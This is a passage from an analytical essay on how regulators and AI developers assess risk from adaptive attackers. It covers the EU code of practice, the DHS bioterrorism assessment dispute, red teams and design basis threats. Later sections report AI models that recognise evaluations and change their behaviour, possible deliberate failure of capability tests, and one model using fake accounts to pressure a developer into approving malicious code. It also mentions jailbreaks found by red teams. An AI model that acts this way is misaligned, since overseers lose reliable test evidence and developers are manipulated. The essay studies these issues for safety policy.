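The European Union asks companies to write scenarios themselves. Its general-purpose AI code of practice, finalised on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Under its commitments, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company has to identify the systemic risks of its model, develop scenarios for each one, test the model, and then model and estimate the risk. The company also sets criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether to go ahead, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, before release. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the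 Code of Practice* (2025).

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. But each company chooses its own scenarios for these risks, whereas the DOE could not choose what its imaginary driller at Yucca Mountain would do. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the drafters had cut detail on risk assessment from the final version, and suggested that the Commission may be hoping companies will reach their own consensus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has started to work toward one. In its guidance, it asks companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact, though each company still fills these in for itself.

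Prescribing a common set of scenarios would make the companies' reports comparable. If one company now finds an acceptable risk of cyberattacks and another doesn't, the difference may come from their models or only from the scenarios they chose. A common set would also stop a developer from choosing a scenario with an incompetent attacker. It would save effort too, because the baseline without AI is the same for everyone and could be estimated once. At SaferAI's price, human experts could estimate all nine of its scenarios for about 90,000 dollars, a trivial sum for these companies. Recruiting the experts would be harder, since only about one in five of those SaferAI approached agreed to take part, and separate exercises at every company would compete for the same few people.

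The main argument against a fixed list of scenarios is that it goes out of date. Barrett and colleagues point out that ransom payments and attackers' methods can change greatly from year to year, and the best AI systems in their models date from October 2025. Companies might also train their safeguards on the listed scenarios and neglect the rest, and attackers could choose a route that isn't on the list. If every company used the same scenarios, they would all miss the same risks, whereas comparing separate lists can at least reveal gaps in each.

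These objections are reasons not to rely on a common set alone. A regulator could prescribe a small set as a minimum, revise it at least twice a year, and require each company to add scenarios for whatever is unusual about its own model. A code that already expects companies to write scenarios would need little change. Publishing the scenarios requires more care than it did at WIPP, where describing a borehole didn't help anyone cause harm. The regulator could publish the type of attacker, the target and the assumed ability of the AI, which is enough to compare companies. It could give the detailed steps only to the people who run the tests.

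## Adversaries who change their plans in response to defences

An adaptive adversary observes the defences and chooses a route accordingly, so an attacker who gives up on one route may succeed by another. By contrast, a thicker waste container would not make WIPP's unwitting driller choose a different place. A marker might, but the driller would then end up over ordinary rock, as the planners want. Because the chance of an attack by any particular route depends partly on what the defenders do, analysts can't estimate it once and leave it in the model, as they can with a drilling rate.

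### How switching spoils an average

Suppose that attackers can choose between two routes. The first succeeds with a probability of 0.3 and the second with a probability of 0.2, and 80 per cent of attacks use the first. The average success rate is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28

A new safeguard then cuts the first route's success rate to 0.05. If attackers keep to their habits, the average falls to

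0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08

and the safeguard seems to have removed more than two-thirds of the risk. But attackers who switch to the second route still succeed with a probability of 0.20. If they all switch, the safeguard has removed less than a third of the risk, and further spending on the first route achieves nothing.

Real attackers would probably fall in between. A fifth of them already used the less promising route, presumably because it suited their skills, and some of the others may be unable to switch to it. If a fraction s of the first route's users switch, the average is 0.08 + 0.12 × s.

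Switching also affects which defence is the better buy. Suppose that the same money could instead lower both routes to 0.125, which is the same total reduction:

| Plan | Average if habits stay fixed | Success of an attacker who picks the better route |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Strengthen the first route only | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Strengthen both routes | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An analyst who treats the 80 per cent as fixed will recommend strengthening only the first route. Strengthening both is better if more than 37.5 per cent of the first route's users would switch. The defender only needs to know whether the fraction is likely to be above that level.

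### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated the probabilities that terrorists would choose a certain target, choose a certain agent, acquire it, and so on. A computer multiplied these probabilities along the branches of an event tree and combined the results with estimates of the harm.

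The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity in this work, but its more basic objection was that the experts had judged terrorists' choices as they would judge the chance of an earthquake or a reactor fault. Five members of the review committee explained this objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that, before September 2001, the same method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

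A small product can be correct, because an assessment adds up a great many such plots. Treating the choice of attack as unrelated to the damage it does would be a more serious mistake. Suppose terrorists could combine ten targets with ten weapons, and that 99 of the combinations would kill 10 people each while the last would kill 3,000. If the experts think all 100 are equally likely, they will expect an attack to kill about 40 people on average, but an attacker who knows which combination is the worst would choose it and kill 3,000.

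In reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its experts came from the intelligence services and had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. One committee member had defended this as entirely possible. DHS also objected that the committee's preferred models assumed an attacker who always knows what will do the most harm, although the US government itself can't always predict this after years of modelling. This objection is strong. In the example, an attacker who has a one in five chance of identifying the worst combination and otherwise picks at random would kill about 630 people on average, far from both 40 and 3,000.

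The two sides also disagreed about how much was wrong. DHS admitted one mathematical error but said it had no effect on the results, and pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". DHS also asked Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had questioned WIPP's Futures Panel, to poll other risk specialists, and they reported that the profession was divided.

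The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a simpler formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) because it ignores correlations among its three terms. Attackers create such correlations when they look for weak targets. If one of two sites is defenceless and the other is impregnable, the average vulnerability suggests that half of all attacks succeed, but they all do because every attacker chooses the defenceless site.

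Cox and Gerald Brown, who had served on the review committee, went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They called the use of such assessments for terrorism "unjustified in general", because terrorists can research their options before deciding. They argued in a reply to Ezell that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts don't. Acting on an estimate can also make it false. If analysts put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent for a port and 40 per cent for an airport, and the government sends all its guards to the port, attackers who can see the guards will go to the airport.

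DHS's argument works reasonably well for ranking threats under present defences, and its White House customer had told the committee that relative rankings were useful. It works much less well for deciding what to buy next, because the experts' probabilities describe terrorists who face today's defences. A stockpile of vaccine against the top-ranked agent would change what those terrorists choose. DHS could ask the experts again, since it had to repeat the assessment every two years, but attackers may switch sooner, and the government would have bought the vaccine before the next assessment. For choosing between defences, the committee was right that the probability of an attacker's action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

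### Games, red teams and a specified attacker

Parnell and colleagues described three replacements, all of which derive the attacker's actions from the attacker's goals. In one, the defender buys defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the best response, and the defender then uses those defences to respond to the attack.

A very small game shows what such a model can add. Suppose that a successful attack on the port would do 3 units of damage and one on the airport would do 1, and that a single patrol stops any attack at the place it is guarding. If the patrol always guards the port, the attacker goes to the airport and does 1 unit of damage. If it guards the port on three days in four, chosen at random, the expected damage is

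- at the port: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- at the airport: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

The attacker can know these odds and still do no better than 0.75, as long as the day's roster stays secret. An analyst who assumed a fixed probability of attack on each site would have no reason to randomise.

But the game requires the attacker's own values, and DHS doubted that anyone could express terrorists' aims as a formula. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a compromise, adversarial risk analysis, which doesn't assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender assigns probabilities to the aims and beliefs the attacker may have, then calculates the attacker's choice for each. Experts still have to guess, but their guesses about the attacker's aims remain usable when the defences change, unlike guesses about the route.

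A red team is a group that defenders employ to attack their own system. It can find routes of attack that nobody had modelled, and it can switch to another route when one closes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses red teams to look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round an AI model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

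A red team's failure to get in is weaker evidence than its success. If each attempt had a 3 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred failures can't comfortably rule out a 3 per cent chance, and at that rate about 30 of 1,000 attempts by real attackers would succeed. Real attackers may also be more skilled or more patient than the testers.

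Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, a specified attacker that a plant must be able to withstand. In the American version, set out in 10 CFR 73.1, the attacker is a well-trained and determined group that may attack at several points with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the finer details secret, and mock attackers test the guards at each plant at least every three years. As with the borehole at Yucca Mountain, the attacker is stipulated without being assigned a probability. But a design basis threat specifies who the attackers are and what they have, and lets them choose the route, while the borehole rule specifies what the intruder does. In the earlier example, a requirement that attacks by any route succeed no more than 10 per cent of the time would have immediately exposed the second route.

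The regulator still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. The commission raised its specification after the attacks of September 2001, but real attackers may exceed the new one.

### People who look for the weakest safeguard

Someone whose request an AI company refuses can reword it, open another account, try a competitor, or download a model that no company supervises. AISI found that protection still varied across companies, so a determined misuser needs only to find the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose. When one company strengthens its safeguards, some of the benefit may be lost as misusers move elsewhere. Numerical models of misuse such as SaferAI's, which hold defences fixed, can't estimate how much.

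The company may not see it in its own records either. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is evidence that some people try. But if blocked attempts fell from 100 a year to 20, the people behind the other 80 might have given up, switched to another company's models, or learned to ask in ways that Anthropic doesn't notice. To tell these apart, companies would have to compare records with one another and look for signs of misuse outside their own products.

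A company can change a safeguard within days of seeing it fail, but not once people have downloaded the model.

A design basis threat would suit this problem better than a fixed list of attacks. A regulator could specify a small group with a certain level of training, a budget, six months, and access to every model on the market. Each company would then have to show how much its model adds to what that group could do, whichever route the group takes. This would stop a company from passing by closing only the routes that the testers used last time.

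### When an AI system recognises the test

Testers usually assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. This is true of a steel canister, because being tested doesn't affect how steel behaves. But an AI system may detect signs that it is being tested, and may then behave differently.

In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on AISI's pre-release tests of new models. In 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people catch an AI system doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

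A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's guidance encourages its models to behave consistently whether or not they are being tested. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had said little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

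A model that behaves well in a test may have been trained better, or it may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

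A calculation with invented numbers shows how much is at stake. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, that a test exposes the tendency 80 per cent of the time, and that a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. It passes with a probability of 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.968, and the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous becomes

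(0.1 × 0.968) / (0.1 × 0.968 + 0.9) ≈ 0.097

The developer has learned almost nothing from the test. This case is extreme because it assumes that the model always changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Repeating the test would help if the model's failures to recognise tests were random, since a dangerous model would then pass 100 tests in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. But if the model recognises certain kinds of test every time, more tests of those kinds would not help.

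A failed test is still a warning, though an AI system might also misbehave because it mistakes a real situation for a test. Evidence from ordinary use becomes more valuable, provided someone can notice bad behaviour there.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests without this being detected. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, the report's most important claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims depend on it. Anthropic takes the absence of signs of severe hidden problems as evidence that there are none, which is reasonable only if such signs would have been visible.

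METR reviewed the argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR made no redactions and did not change its conclusions.

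METR's reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. It also depends on tests of ability, which a model could deliberately fail. Cotra (2026) also argued, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the published tests. A developer could partly address this by reporting results separately for cases where the model seemed to recognise the test and cases where it did not. If the model behaves the same way in both, the results deserve more trust.

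### Could an AI safety case leave out deliberate acts?

Repository safety cases exclude deliberate intrusion, and US nuclear power regulation has a similar exclusion. Under 10 CFR 50.13, the owner of a plant need not design it to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. This exclusion is easier to justify because defending the country against hostile states is the government's job.

An AI company could make the same argument. Intelligence agencies know more about attackers than its engineers do, and the police can arrest people. If another body handles security, the company can publish its safety case while the security plan stays secret. Its engineers can concentrate on accidents, which they understand, and avoid a dispute about motives like the one DHS had with its reviewers. The company could add that, as with a repository, the people who knowingly cause harm are responsible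 for it.

This argument works only if some body has accepted the task and has the means to do it. At a nuclear plant, the regulator that licenses the reactor also sets the design basis threat and tests the guards, so the security plan covers an attack by a group of saboteurs even if the accident analysis does not. With AI, often only the company sees a misuser's requests, and it controls the safeguards inside the model. The police will usually hear of the misuse afterwards, if at all.

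The exclusion would also leave out much more of the danger for AI than it does at WIPP. A thief at WIPP has to get through 655 metres of rock and salt. An AI company sells access to its product, so someone who wants to misuse it may need only an account.

The exclusion is hardest to justify for an AI system that behaves badly of its own accord. The responsibility argument concerns later people who make an informed choice, but here the developer trained the system. If the safety case excluded "deliberate" acts by an AI, a developer could leave the system's most serious failures out of the assessment by showing that the system had planned them.

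Anthropic did not take this course. In its report on harm that its models might cause on their own, it separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where a person or an AI makes a model misbehave on purpose, is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises Anthropic's argument, which is that this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would have a motive, and finds it unsatisfying. The claim about motives is particularly weak, because it is a guess about an adversary's choice, of the kind that Brown and Cox warned against. Anthropic could instead specify an insider with certain skills and access, and ask a red team to play the part.

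A narrower exclusion would be defensible. A government security agency could take over the defence of AI companies' computers against foreign states, planning for a specified attacker and running regular exercises. The safety case could then cite the agency's findings. It would still cover misuse by customers and the behaviour of the models. It would also cover the consequences of a model being stolen, because the thieves could run it without the company's safeguards.
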